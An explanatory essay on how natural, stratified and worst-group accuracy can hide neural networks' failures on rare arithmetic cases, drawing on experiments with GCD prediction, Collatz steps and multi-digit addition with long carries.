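Base 2 is an extreme case. With log-uniform operands and outcomes, the best network learned 17 answers, ten more than with natural proportions, but its natural accuracy was 16.5% instead of 81.6%. Someone who looked only at the count would think the network had improved. Charton explains that it failed to learn the answer 1 "for lack of examples". This explanation is probably incomplete, because 1 was still the most common answer in training, at 19% of pairs. A network that failed only on 1 could still get up to 39.2% of random pairs right, so this one must be missing other common answers as well.

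### Uniform outcomes: a different answer at every epoch

Charton next made all outcomes from 1 to 100 equally common in training, using the same procedure that produced the stratified test set. In base 10, the number of outcomes the network got right rose in stable steps from 10 to 17, but natural accuracy jumped up and down. It fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% one epoch later. The network got 14 outcomes right at both epochs, but only seven of them were the same.

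The network's outputs explain the jump. Like the earlier base-10 network, it sorted pairs into classes by which products of 2 and 5 divide both numbers, and gave nearly all pairs in a class the same output. The table shows its most common outputs for four classes.

| Correct answers in the class | Output at epoch 266 | Output at epoch 267 | Output at epoch 268 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, … | 1 | 11 or 19 | 73 |
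| 2, 6, 14, 18, … | 2 | 66 | 26 |
| 4, 12, … | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 15, … | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Natural accuracy | 81% | 6% | 4% |

With natural proportions, 1 is the best guess for the first class because it is correct for 84% of the pairs. If outcomes are uniform instead, the class contains 40 equally common answers, so 1, 19 and 73 are each right 2.5% of the time. Training then favors none of them, and the network's prediction changes from one epoch to the next.

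The network gets one answer in each class right whichever member it chooses, so the number of correct answers equals the number of classes. Natural accuracy, however, depends heavily on which member it chooses. For the first class, an output of 1 adds 60.8 percentage points, whereas an output of 73 adds about 0.01. For the 14 answers that were right at epoch 267, the inverse-square law gives a natural accuracy of 5.8%, which matches the measured 6%.

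Natural accuracy is also misleading here, because the networks at epochs 266 and 267 can make almost the same distinctions between pairs even though their accuracies are 75 points apart. A program that replaced each output with the smallest member of its class should raise natural accuracy to about 84% at either epoch, without further training.

### Base 1000: 95 answers, but not the commonest

In base 1000, training on uniform outcomes produced a much higher stratified score. Up to epoch 180, the network behaved like the one in base 10, with 14 classes and one output for each. It then learned to test for divisibility by 11, 3 and 7, in that order, and by epoch 400 it predicted 41 GCDs correctly. Its outputs also became less consistent. For pairs with a GCD of 1, it gave 18 different outputs, none of which was 1, and the most common appeared only 13% of the time. The frequencies Charton lists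 for the answers 1 to 5 imply that natural accuracy was at most about 16% at this point.

The network then began to learn individual answers, starting with the largest, which belong to the smallest classes. By epoch 740, Charton counts 95 of the 100 answers as correct. The worst results were for the three commonest answers: the network was right on 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% of those with a GCD of 2 and 85% of those with a GCD of 3. Even if it was right on every other pair, its natural accuracy was at most

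0.43 × 60.79% + 0.74 × 15.20% + 0.85 × 6.75% + 17.26% = 60.4%.

A program that always answered 1 would score 60.8%. The base-1000 network trained on data in natural proportions learned only 22 answers, but its calculated score is about 94%.

The stratified score hides this failure because each answer has a weight of only 1%. The errors on 1, 2 and 3 together lower the score by 0.57 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.98 points. Unlike in the earlier experiments, partial successes add up here, so a score of 95 no longer means that the network can reliably find 95 answers. Worst-group accuracy was about zero for all the earlier networks, but here it reveals the problem because it is no more than 43%.

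An appendix to the paper gives a lower count, 71, for the best of three base-1000 networks trained on the same mix for 1,200 epochs, and does not explain the difference. Networks trained on uniform operands and outcomes learned 99 answers in four other bases. Charton does not report natural accuracy for these networks, so it is unclear whether they have the same problem with common answers.

### Balancing a test set and balancing a training set

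Balancing a test set changes what is measured but not the network, so accuracy within each stratum stays the same, apart from sampling error. Balancing a training set changes the network by giving errors on rare cases more weight during training and errors on common cases less, which can lower accuracy on the common cases.

Charton could see this loss of natural accuracy because both test sets stayed the same whatever the training mix. Developers who balance a data set before splitting off a random hold-out also balance the hold-out. If Charton had done this with uniform outcomes, the hold-out would have been a stratified test set, and the base-1000 network would have scored about 95% on it. Without a natural test set, Charton would not have seen that the network was less accurate on random pairs than a program that always answers 1.

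Poor results on a balanced test can also be a reason to change the training data. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a preprint, describes a transformer that learned to sort four whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. Its accuracy on this distribution was perfect, but on inputs with one number of each length from one to four digits, its accuracy stayed below 10% throughout training. Only about 17 in a million uniformly drawn inputs have this form, so failing on all of them would lower natural accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points. The researchers switched to a training set with more numbers of different lengths and more numbers close to each other in value, which the transformer had also sorted poorly.

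### When a uniform training mix is best in theory

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives the best training mix for a very simple learner. The work is a Russian journal article with an English translation posted as a preprint. In the model, there are K kinds of case. Kind k makes up a share p_k of the cases in use and a share π_k of the training examples, which a developer can choose. The learner masters a kind completely the first time it sees an example, and never forgets it. After D training examples, it has mastered kind k with probability 1 − (1 − π_k)^D, so its expected natural accuracy is the sum over all kinds of

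p_k × [1 − (1 − π_k)^D].

The mix that maximises this sum is

π_k = 1 − (K − 1) × p_k^(−α) / (p₁^(−α) + … + p_K^(−α)), where α = 1/(D − 1).

If the formula gives a negative share, the best mix leaves out the rarest kinds, and the formula is applied to the rest. As the training budget D grows, α approaches zero, so every p_k^(−α) approaches 1 and every share approaches 1/K. The best mix therefore approaches uniform only when the budget is large. In Novikov's example, four kinds of case make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the cases in use.

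| Training examples | Best training mix | Natural accuracy with best mix | With natural proportions | With uniform mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 61.3% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

With five examples, the mix with the highest natural accuracy leaves out the rarest kind altogether. Novikov points out that this contradicts the common practice of including at least a few examples of every class. Under the same model, that mix has a stratified accuracy of 63.5% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, while the uniform mix has 76.3% on both. A developer who wanted the highest stratified accuracy would do best with a uniform mix, whatever the number of examples.

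The model does not describe Charton's networks well. By epoch 740, the base-1000 network had seen 222 million pairs with only 100 different answers. That is a very large budget by the model's standards, so a uniform mix should be nearly ideal, yet the network got most pairs with a GCD of 1 wrong. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer, generalisation and interference between different kinds of case. Charton's networks have to generalise to new pairs, and until they can distinguish a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 73, examples of one also affect their output for the other.

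### Experiments with common and rare cases

The preprint *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) measured this kind of interference directly. Small networks learned a sine curve that was shifted up by 0.8 in one region, the exception. Sabatelli varied the share of the 256 training points in that region from 2.5% to 40%. At 2.5%, the networks moved more than 0.5 of the way up towards the shifted curve, fell back by about 0.5 towards the ordinary curve, and then recovered. At 40%, they hardly fell back at all.

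In Sabatelli's main experiment, where about 15% of the points were exceptions, error on the exceptions rose several-fold while error on ordinary points kept falling. A developer who stopped training at that stage could have a network that had become worse on rare cases despite improving on common ones. The effect was almost absent for one of the four curves Sabatelli tested.

Other networks are much less sensitive to the training mix. In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM* (2025; preprint 2026), Pasternak trained small networks to add and multiply modulo 61, keeping only the remainder after division by 61. One experiment made pairs in which both numbers are divisible by 3 up to ten times as likely as other pairs to enter the training set. At ten times, their share would rise from about 11% to more than half. Another experiment changed the weight given to answers divisible by 3. The networks'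 test accuracy stayed nearly the same unless the training set left out those answers completely.

Kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples, did much worse on the same data. Their accuracy fell even when every pair had the same weight, because Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement and some pairs never appeared. Removing the duplicates made almost no difference, and accuracy rose nearly in proportion to the number of distinct pairs. Most of the apparent harm from imbalance therefore came from a shortage of distinct pairs.

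Pasternak's training data was much less imbalanced than Charton's. A weight of ten is small compared with the natural GCD distribution, in which 1 is 10,000 times as common as 100. The thesis also tested only simple feedforward networks, not transformers, so its results do not show that the training mix is unimportant for arithmetic in general. Rebalancing does not always help transformers either. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), it did not improve accuracy on Collatz steps, another arithmetic task, and sometimes reduced it to zero.

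When common cases make up more of a training set of fixed size, there are usually fewer rare ones, so it is hard to tell which change causes a failure. In the preprint *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes. They trained world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop, on simulated collisions. Each scene followed a physical rule that set how bouncy the objects were, how their masses compared, or both. Rare rules always made up 5% of the training draws, while common rules made up 5%, 20% or 80%, and other cases filled the rest. The number of rare examples therefore stayed the same on average as the share of common rules grew.

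For each test, the researchers gave a model a video demonstrating the rule, and the model then predicted a collision from a different starting position. They compared its prediction with two simulated futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a common rule, to see whether errors shifted towards the common rule. In the paper's illustrated examples, predictions from MaNGO, an existing method, followed the common rule after the collision, although the video had demonstrated a rare one.

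To correct this, Xiao and colleagues used their method, RIFT, instead of rebalancing the training data. RIFT scores each rule from training by how well it explains the video, then adds an adjustable bonus for rules that were frequent in training. A rare rule scores higher than a common one if its advantage in explaining the video is larger than the difference in their bonuses. Setting the bonus to zero removes this direct preference for common rules without retraining the network. In two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for MaNGO, the next best method. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from controlling the bonus. When RIFT was given the whole video instead of a short segment, the size of the bonus affected its predictions less.

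## Collatz steps: reading the learned cases off the accuracy score

In the divisor experiments, Charton could sort the test pairs by their correct answer because a hundred answers covered nearly all of them. Many arithmetic functions have too many answers for that. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan studied one that takes 23.5 million different values on the first 50 million odd numbers. They found the strata by looking at which inputs their networks got right. If we know these strata, their frequencies and the order in which networks learn them, we can work out which cases a network has learned from its accuracy.

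### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number and applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, which takes k rounds. It then halves until the result is odd again, which takes k' rounds. An example in Charton's slides *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery* starts from 27. The first loop gives 41 and then 62, which is even, so k is 2. One halving gives 31, which is odd, so k' is 1 and the step ends at 31.

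Any odd n can be written as 2^k·m − 1, where m is odd and k is the number of times 2 divides n + 1. Each round of the first loop replaces one factor of 2 in n + 1 with a factor of 3, so the loop ends at 3^k·m − 1. For 27, n + 1 is 2² × 7, and the loop ends at 3² × 7 − 1 = 62.

Half of all odd numbers have a k of 1, a quarter have a k of 2, and so on, and the values of k' follow the same pattern. Charton and Narayanan prove that k and k' are independent, so the pair (k, k') occurs in a fraction 2^−(k+k') of odd inputs. The pair (1,1) occurs in 25% of them, and (2,1) and (1,2) occur in 12.5% each.

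The researchers trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers each, drawn uniformly up to 10¹². They tested each transformer on 100,000 more numbers drawn the same way, and counted an output as correct only if every digit was right. Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. All but one of the 28 odd bases scored below 83%, and most of them clustered around 56%, 71% and 82%.

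### Finding the strata from the errors

The base-15 and base-17 networks both scored about 82%. On the same 100,000 inputs, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on only about 3,200, so something about the inputs themselves had to explain the failures.

Charton and Narayanan then grouped the inputs by their remainder after division by a power of two. When the power was large enough, the networks got either more than 95% or less than 1% of each group right. The table shows the results for base 11, using remainders after division by 16.

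| Remainder | Last four binary digits | Loop lengths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | (1,1) | 99.9% |
| 9 | 1001 | (1,1) | 99.9% |
| 11 | 1011 | (2,1) | 96.6% |
| 7 | 0111 | k = 3, any k' | 0.9% |
| 3, 5, 13, 15 | 0011, 0101, 1101, 1111 | All other pairs | Under 0.1% |

The eight odd remainders are equally common, so these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 37.2%. The measured value was 37.3%.

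Coarser groups would have hidden the pattern. Grouping the inputs by their remainder after division by 8 would combine the remainders 3 and 11 from the table, and the base-11 network would score about 48% on the combined group. It would seem to have half-learned the group, when it had learned one half and failed on the other.

The remainders determine the loop lengths. If n is 8p + 1, for example, one round gives 12p + 2 and one halving then gives 6p + 1, which is odd, so the pair is always (1,1). The researchers prove that each pair corresponds to exactly one binary ending of k + k' + 1 digits. The last digit of an odd number is always 1, so only the other k + k' digits can vary, which again gives each pair a frequency of 2^−(k+k').

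Machine-learning researchers call the general task error slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as finding groups of validation examples on which a fixed model's average error exceeds its overall error by some margin, while keeping each group as coherent as possible. Without the coherence condition, the set of all errors would count as a discovery. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and recovers interpretable groups in synthetic arithmetic and English text.

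Searching one model's errors can also turn up groups that differ only by chance. That is unlikely here, because the same binary endings recur across bases and the theorem links them to the calculation.

### Accuracy plateaus as sums of frequencies

Accuracy rises in steps during training. Unlike in the divisor experiments, the levels are the same in different bases. Each level equals the total frequency of the pairs learned so far. The table compares these totals with the final scores of networks that stopped at each level.

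| New pairs | Pairs learned | Sum of frequencies | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 25% | 24.8% (base 3) |
| (2,1) | 2 | 37.5% | 37.3% (base 11) |
| (1,2), (3,1) | 4 | 56.25% | 55.9% (base 19) |
| (1,3), (2,2), (4,1) | 7 | 71.875% | 71.4% (base 27) |
| (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (5,1) | 11 | 82.8% | 82.6% (base 9) |

At level s, the learned set contains every pair with k + k' ≤ s, plus the pair (s,1). Adding up the frequencies gives an accuracy of

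1 − (2s + 1)/2^(s+1).

The next value, for s = 6, is 89.8%, and the base-26 network scored 89.3%.

Frequency alone does not explain the order, since (3,1) is only half as common as (1,2) but belongs to the same level. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the networks learn to distinguish one more binary digit at each level. At 37.5% accuracy, a network treats inputs ending in 01 as (1,1) and those ending in 11 as (2,1). At 56.25%, it treats those ending in 001 as (1,1), 101 as (1,2), 011 as (2,1) and 111 as (3,1). They do not know how networks do this in odd bases, where no single digit shows whether a number is odd. When they trained networks to convert numbers from odd bases into bases 2, 8, 24 and 32, all scored below 0.2%.

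Results on a simpler task support this explanation of the plateaus. The researchers trained networks to output only the result of the first loop, so that k' no longer mattered. The plateaus moved to about 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.8%, which are the shares of inputs with k up to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The score identifies the learned pairs only because the order of learning is known. An accuracy of 37.5% could also come from learning (1,1) and (1,2), and 25% could come from learning (2,1) and (1,2) without (1,1). Ruling out these combinations required the grouped results.

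*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, describes a general model of this kind, in which a network's loss is roughly the sum of the frequencies of the skills it has not learned. If there are many rare skills, the loss can fall smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly. The early Collatz steps are easy to see because each raises accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the later ones are too small to stand out.

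### What 99.7% leaves out

The base-24 network made 243 errors on its 100,000 test inputs. It was right on 43% of the inputs with a k of 10 and on none with a k of 11 or more. Only 2^−10 of odd numbers have such a large k, so missing them all lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. But k can be as high as 39 for inputs up to 10¹², so the failures cover 29 of the 39 possible values of k.

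The network had seen such inputs in training, since about 146,000 of the 300 million training examples should have had a k of exactly 11. There is little evidence about larger values of k, because a natural test set of this size contains only one or two inputs with a k of 17 or more.

A stratified test set would fix this, and a program can build one in three steps:

1. Choose k.
2. Draw an odd number m uniformly from 1 up to 10¹²/2^k.
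3. Use n = 2^k·m − 1 as the input, and run the two loops to get the correct answer.

With k = 12 and m = 5, the input is 20,479. The first loop ends at 2,657,204, and two halvings give the answer, 664,301. To balance k' as well, the program can choose the binary ending for each pair of k and k'.

The range of inputs limits how many have a large k. There are 1,863 inputs with a k of 28 but only one, 2³⁹ − 1, with a k of 39. A test set with 1,000 different inputs for each k could therefore cover k from 1 to 28. If the base-24 network still failed when k was 11 or more, it would score at most 34% on this set. Charton and Narayanan generated training data in nearly the same way, but they report no scores on a balanced test set.

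### Right calculation, wrong loop length

For most bases, the wrong outputs are as regular as the correct ones. In base 27, 75.5% of them equal the correct answer multiplied by a power of two, because the network carries out the first loop correctly and then halves too few times. It has learned up to three halvings when k is 1, up to two when k is 2, and one when k is 3 or 4. When an input needs more, the network performs the most halvings it has learned for that k. For example, 53 becomes 80 after one round and then needs four halvings to reach 5. Under this rule, the network would stop after three and output 10.

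The frequencies of the pairs also predict how common these errors are.

| Inputs, base 27 | Calculated share | Measured share | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pairs | 71.9% | 71.4% | Correct answer |
| k up to 4, k' too large | 21.9% | 21.6% | Correct answer times 2, 4, 8 or more |
| k of 5 or more | 6.25% | 7.0% | Result of too few rounds and one halving |

In even bases, the wrong outputs are usually only close to a power-of-two multiple. Every answer in the training data is odd, and an odd number written in an even base always has an odd last digit, so these networks almost always output an odd number. Of the base-26 network's 10,675 errors, only 328 were exact multiples. About 80% were either near multiples or near multiples with the last digit or two missing.

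The best networks do not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that, in over 90% of failures, the model does the correct calculation but misjudges the loop lengths. One round too few would make the output about a third too small, and one halving too few would double it, but in base 24, 84% of the wrong outputs are within 1% of the correct answer. In one example, only two of the ten digits are wrong, both in the middle. For these inputs, the base-24 network seems to have found suitable loop lengths and made an arithmetic mistake.

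### Whether a failed stratum is unlearned

The base-27 network scores almost zero on inputs with the pair (1,4), but it gets the first loop and three of the four halvings right. A short program could correct these errors by halving every output until it is odd. Correct outputs are already odd, so they would not change, and accuracy would rise from 71.4% to 93.0% without further training. In base 3, the same correction would raise accuracy from 24.8% to 49.7%.

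But the program would be supplying the rule for when to stop, which the network lacks. The network treats (1,4), (1,5) and (1,6) as if they were all (1,3), so it has learned nothing that separates these strata. A per-stratum accuracy of zero correctly shows that the network cannot do the whole calculation on these inputs, but not which part is missing, which a developer would need to know to fix it.

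Charton and Narayanan suggest that the networks behave as if they already had the general formula and only needed to recognise new loop lengths. Their evidence is that accuracy on a new pair becomes nearly perfect almost at once. Results on other tasks make this less certain. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers trained on tasks that require tracking a changing state learned separate solutions for different sequence lengths, with little or no benefit from sharing between lengths.

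Looking inside a network can show whether it holds information that its outputs do not use. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained transformers on single Collatz steps, n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. After 2,000 training steps in base 8, a simple classifier could tell odd inputs from even ones with 99.7% accuracy using the internal state of the encoder, the part that reads the input, but the network's outputs were right only 38% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last digit in base 8 already shows whether a number is odd.

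Gomezjurado also froze a trained encoder and paired it with a new decoder, the part that writes the output. In the main experiment, this network reached 70% accuracy after 24,000 steps, compared with 66,000 for one trained from scratch. That suggests the decoder was slowing the network's learning. But in two repeat runs with different training data, the networks trained from scratch finished with higher accuracy, 94.4% against 54.4% and 96.4% against 93.6%.

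Language models show similar gaps. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model consistently ranks the correct answer to a factual question above wrong ones but almost never produces it, even over many attempts. The cause can be a misplaced threshold for choosing an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%, but the difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no" still separated most valid cases from invalid ones, so the information had reached the output.

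### Rebalancing the training data

Networks learn common pairs first, so Charton and Narayanan tried making large values of k more common in training. They drew k from 1 to 16, either uniformly or log-uniformly, and left the distribution of k' unchanged. Similar changes had greatly improved the divisor networks. On the Collatz task, accuracy on the natural test set fell to 1.3% or less for every odd base, and from 89.5% to 49.3% for base 50 with uniform k.

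The researchers conclude that networks need the natural imbalance, at least in odd bases, to learn the pairs in steps. Their conclusion fits the results but does not explain how the imbalance helps. A uniform k cuts the share of (1,1) from 25% to about 3%, which might leave a network without an easy case to learn first. But with log-uniform k the share is still about 15%, and networks failed in odd bases there too. *Mathematical Discovery*, a later set of slides by Charton, lists the role of the data distribution as an open question.

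The results for even bases are also more mixed than the paper's summary, which says the change lowered accuracy or at best did not improve it. With log-uniform k, accuracy rose in 12 of the 28 even bases, including from 90.3% to 97.3% in base 54. Some of these differences may be chance, since the paper's two ordinary base-26 runs differ by more than six points.

The natural test set was also a poor way to judge the experiment, because a network that learned every input with a k of 11 or more would gain only a tenth of a point. In base 24, accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% after rounding, which allows at most about 50 errors in 100,000 inputs. About 98 of those 100,000 inputs should have a k of 11 or more, so the rebalanced network was probably right on at least half of them, whereas the original got none. Rebalancing may therefore have worked in base 24 on the cases it was meant to help, but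 only a stratified test could confirm it.

Gomezjurado found a clearer failure on single Collatz steps. Calculating 3n + 1 for an odd input can produce a carry that passes through several digits. Training on more odd numbers with long carries left accuracy on odd inputs at 91.5%, while accuracy on even inputs fell to 26.9%. With the longer-carry odd numbers removed from training, accuracy on even inputs stayed at 99.9%, but accuracy on odd inputs never rose above 38.3%.

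## Addition: long carries that random test sums almost never contain

In the Collatz experiments, the best network failed on about 0.1% of a random test set, enough to show up in its score. The hardest additions, in which a carry travels across many columns, are much rarer. Each extra column makes such a carry less likely by a fixed factor, so a large random test set may contain none of these sums.

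### The Neural GPU and its perfect score

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced a network that writes both numbers into a grid and applies the same small set of operations to the whole grid once for each symbol of the input, so longer numbers get more steps of calculation. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, counting an answer as correct only if every bit was right. The table compares its results on addition with those of two other designs.

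| Length of numbers | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also scored 100% on multiplying 2,000-bit numbers. Each result came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits.

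A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) examined how such networks fail. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, they trained Neural GPUs that got more than 99% of random sums right, even when the numbers were much longer than those in training. But these networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps. In decimal addition, most stopped working reliably after six steps.

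The two papers may be consistent. If the first paper's 2,000-bit test numbers were random, almost none of the sums would have needed a carry that long.

### How often random sums need a long carry

In binary, a column starts a carry when both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. When exactly one bit is 1, which happens half the time, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one. A carry therefore passes through the next k columns with probability 2^−k, the figure Price and colleagues give. For 20 columns, this is about one in a million.

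Long numbers offer many places for a carry to start. In the sum of two random n-bit numbers, the expected number of carries that pass through at least k columns is

(n − k) × 1/4 × 2^−k.

When two random 2,000-bit numbers are added, a carry passes through 20 or more columns in only about one sum in 2,100. A network that got all of these sums wrong and the rest right would still score 99.95%. The longest carry in a typical 2,000-bit sum passes through only about nine columns, so testing on numbers 100 times longer than the training numbers is a demanding test of length but hardly tests long carries.

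Long carries are even rarer in decimal. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and start a carry. Another ten add up to exactly 9, and these produce a carry only if they receive one. A carry chain therefore has a 1/10 chance of extending through each further column. In 55,555 + 44,445, the units start a carry and the other four columns all add up to 9, so the carry passes through every column and gives 100,000.

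The expected number of carries that pass through at least k columns whose digits add up to 9 in a random n-digit sum is (n − k) × 0.45 × 10^−k. The table shows how many of these carries to expect in a million random sums.

| Columns of 9 that the carry passes through | 5-digit numbers | 10-digit numbers | 13-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 180,000 | 405,000 | 540,000 |
| At least 2 | 13,500 | 36,000 | 49,500 |
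| At least 4 | 45 | 270 | 405 |
| At least 6 | Impossible | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| At least 8 | Impossible | 0.009 | 0.02 |

A program can easily build a test set with equal numbers of each kind. It picks a starting column and gives it two digits that add up to 10 or more, then fills the next k columns with pairs that add up to 9. The column after those gets a pair that does not add up to 9, and the remaining columns get random digits. For k = 2, starting from the units, this could produce 32,147 + 13,856 = 46,003. The program also has to check that the random digits have not created a longer carry elsewhere.

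A test set for long carries needs matching sums in which the columns whose digits add to 9 receive no carry. Otherwise, a network that always wrote 0 and carried 1 in those columns would get the long carries right without having learned when to carry.

### Training the same network 1,121 times

Price and colleagues tested whether some networks learn long carries by luck. They trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different random seeds and measured the carry length at which each network began to get more than half of the sums wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for nearly all the others (5.5%). It was 52 or more for about 1% of the networks, and 112 for the best one.

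Accuracy on random test sums would hardly distinguish these two groups, because fewer than one in 10,000 sums of two random 100-digit numbers needs a carry of seven or more steps. A developer who used that accuracy to choose the best of many training runs would therefore have almost no information about how well each run handles long carries.

Price and colleagues estimated that this method would take about 200 million training runs to find a network that handles 1,000-digit carries. The figures they quote for 33, 52 and 112 digits lie roughly on a power law, and extending it to 1,000 digits gives a few million runs instead. Either number is too large for the method to be practical.

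They also added sums with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could run for more than 20. The resulting networks usually got carries of length 20 right but not those of length 30. The extra examples fixed the cases that had been possible but rare in training, but not the separate failure on carries longer than any the networks could have seen.

Multiplication had similar gaps. Networks with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often when the calculation needed long carries. They also failed on some easy problems padded with zeros. One network correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but not when each number had 99 leading zeros, and it failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. The probability that a random 100-digit string starts with 99 zeros is 10^−99, so a random test would almost certainly never include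 one. The zero-padded failures differed from seed to seed, and averaging several networks could remove them, but all the networks failed on long carries.

### Small transformers that look only two columns ahead

A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has a particular difficulty with carries, because it has to write the first digit before it has worked out the others. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied how a one-layer transformer deals with this when adding 5-digit numbers. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the network combines three pieces of information:

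- the sum of the two digits in that column;
- whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9;
- whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but not for 445 + 555, where it passes through two. Under this procedure, the network would calculate 1,445 + 1,555 as 2,000 instead of 3,000. To determine whether to carry into the thousands column, it checks only the hundreds and tens. Both add up to 9, so it adds no carry and misses the one that starts in the units.

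A network using this procedure should fail when a carry passes through two or more columns of 9, which happens in 1.35% of random 5-digit sums. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a one-layer network of this kind got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%. The network's accuracy of nearly 99% is therefore close to what one would expect if it failed on almost every such carry and got everything else right.

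Quirke and colleagues then changed 60% of the training data to include more known hard cases and left the other 40% random. For addition, their program took a random pair of numbers and changed some digits of one so that those columns added up to 9. For subtraction, it produced more questions with negative answers and more with two identical numbers. An early network had answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the numbers were identical. Two random 6-digit numbers are identical in one question in a million, and the program raised the share of such questions in the training data to 0.6%.

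Quirke and colleagues report that adding more long carries to the training data sped up training but did not reduce the final error. Giving the one-layer network more attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, did not help either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers and three heads. Quirke and Barez also trained a one-layer network on extra cascading carries, and it still could not handle them. In this case, the low score on the rare stratum pointed to a limit of the network as well as a shortage of examples.

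### What a million test questions can show

With two layers and the enriched training data, nearly all the addition networks became very accurate. Those for 5 to 13 digits made zero to three errors per million questions, the 14-digit network made 199, and the 15-digit network made 10. The seven networks trained only on subtraction did worse. Two made one or two errors per million, and the other five made between 487 and 6,672. Of all 46 networks, including those trained on both operations, 29 met the researchers' standard of fewer than ten errors per million.

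The researchers do not say how they chose the test questions, so it is unclear how much this proves about long carries. The one-layer network's error rate suggests that the questions were mostly random, since the network would have made many more errors on a test set with as high a share of 9s as the training data.

If the questions were random, a million of them were enough to test 5-digit addition thoroughly. About 45 of the sums should include a carry that passes through all four higher columns, so a network that made no errors has probably learned to handle such carries. For longer numbers, the same score is weaker evidence. A 10-digit network that failed on every carry through six or more columns whose digits sum to 9 would make about two errors in a million, well within the limit of nine.

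The researchers have other evidence for the longest carries. They report that their networks solve sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, where the carry passes through nine columns. They also looked inside the networks and derived a method that works from left to right for carries of any length. It sorts each column into one of three types:

- A total of 8 or less produces no carry.
- A total of 10 or more produces a carry.
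- A total of 9 is uncertain, and takes its value from the column to its right.

The units column receives no carry, so its digits alone determine whether it produces one, and that settles any columns still uncertain. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds digits each sum to 9, so each of those columns produces a carry only if it receives one. The units produce a carry, so the tens and hundreds do too.

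An automated search found the components this method requires in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In four of them, the researchers also replaced internal values with those from another question and found that changing the carry changed the answer digit they expected it to change. This evidence doesn't depend on how often long carries occur in a test set. But it is weaker for the largest networks, because the more detailed experiments covered only 6-digit and 8-digit networks, apart from a few tests at other sizes.

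### Language models tested by type of carry

Language models that have learned arithmetic from ordinary text can have the same weakness. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each model had to complete prompts such as "147 + 255 =" without writing out any steps. On 5,000 sums of two 3-digit numbers, Mistral got 93.4% right, Gemma 96.5% and Llama-3 99.2%.

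The researchers then built five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The shares in the table are calculated for random digits, assuming the answer has three digits.

| Type of sum | Example | Share of random sums | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 | 25% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 20% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
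| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 4.5% | 77% | 80% | 100% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 45% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| No carry, tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 | 5.5% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

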